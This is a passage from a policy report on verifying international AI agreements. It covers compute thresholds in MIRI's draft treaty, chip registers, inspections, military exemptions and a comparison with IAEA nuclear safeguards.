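| Satellite images and power data | Large sites, but not what their chips are doing | Location and size | In use for large sites | Images, yes; utility records, no |
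| Chip registers and location checks | Missing or relocated chips | Who owns how much computing power | Registers possible within a year; secure location checks unproven | Only for chips in member states |
| Inspection of data centres | Missing chips and forbidden connections | Layout and equipment | Technically possible now, with no agreement to allow it | No |
| Recomputing samples of declared work | False descriptions of jobs | Code and data, unless a trusted site protects them | No trusted site exists | No |
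| Embedded evaluators | Hidden incidents and broken internal rules | Potentially almost everything | First trials under way | The company must agree, and its government can object |
| Whistleblower protection | Anything that staff know | Whatever staff disclose | Available, but weak across borders | Partly |

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that governments with enough political will could probably verify many agreements on AI, even at short notice, although most of the methods they examined still needed years of research. They propose relying on physical access in the meantime, since inspectors who can enter a data centre depend less on secure chips. This is a problem for a coalition, because such access is what frontier states have so far been least willing to give foreigners.

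Researchers outside MIRI have reached a similar view. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features built into chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They too warn that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

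Several layers of verification are more likely to catch a breach than one. If six layers each had a 40% chance of catching a breach, and they were fully independent, together they would catch it about 95% of the time. In practice they would be less independent, because a government that controls a site could interfere with the devices, the chips and the staff at once.

### MIRI's draft agreement

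In 2025 MIRI published a full draft of a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025 that took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train.

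The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. At the rate assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single group could not exceed the upper limit quickly. But it could reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and enter the range that requires approval. If someone managed to link 100 such groups over the internet without losing efficiency, they could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in the same 18 days.

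Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the number of chips an inspector has to look for would drop from 29,000 to 290. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research attributes a sevenfold saving to one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models.

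For this reason, the draft would restrict research into more efficient methods as well as large training runs. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research restrictions would still be the most intrusive part of the agreement and the hardest to verify, because research can be done without electrical infrastructure that inspectors could detect. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. An alternative would be to lower the limit on training runs by two-thirds each year, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

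Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for any of this and propose getting there in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency. Who would do the checking matters to middle powers. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and other influential states might join later. The draft also supports each of the two countries' own efforts to verify the other's compliance. Finland had the same right to inspect as the superpowers under the 1986 Stockholm rules, but it would have to negotiate for that right under this draft.

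### Undeclared sites and military exemptions

Registers, inspections and recomputing all begin with what a state chooses to declare. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders might be able to find an undeclared data centre if it has more than 50,000 AI chips, which would draw about 70 megawatts on the assumptions used here. They would not rely on a search to find smaller ones. For those, an investigation would depend more on purchase records showing chips that never arrived at a registered site, or on someone who had worked at the undeclared one.

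Known military sites pose a similar problem. Both frontier states use AI in their armed forces and would probably refuse to let foreigners inspect those computers. If an agreement exempted a base with 5,000 chips, the base could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about nineteen months. A small exemption would therefore do little to weaken a 10²⁶ limit but would make a 10²⁴ limit ineffective.

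Negotiators could cap the number of exempt chips at a military base and let inspectors count them at the gate. The inspectors would learn how much computing power the base had, but not what it was for. They would also need to check for data cables, because a base connected to a large civilian site could use that site's chips. Companies that sell the same models to armies and the public would have an incentive to describe a doubtful project as military.

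### The comparison with the IAEA

Støre compared his proposed AI institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors mostly count nuclear material. A state without nuclear weapons declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare its records with what they can weigh and measure, and use seals and cameras to detect any removal between visits. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb.

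AI chips have something in common with nuclear material. They are scarce, a few factories produce them, and nobody can train a frontier model without them. The registers, seals and surprise visits used to monitor nuclear material would work fairly well for chips too.

The IAEA also benefits from physical traces. In 1992 its inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one that has been serving customers. The finished model is a file that its owner can copy in hours and carry away on a few disks, so inspectors could find every chip in place after a copy has left the building. There is also no stable equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous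 model falls as algorithms improve.

The IAEA has also had trouble with undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, which they had been visiting regularly. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a state has not declared as nuclear sites. Each country had to accept the protocol separately, and some never did. When the agency asked in 1993 to see two suspected waste sites in North Korea, the government refused and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

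The military exemption has a precedent too. A state without nuclear weapons may take uranium out of normal inspection to fuel submarines, and Australia and Brazil are working out with the agency how that would work.

The comparison is weakest on which states the agency inspects. Its full inspection system applies to states that have given up nuclear weapons. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open and keep their weapons work closed. Støre's institution would have to start with AI laboratories in the United States and China.
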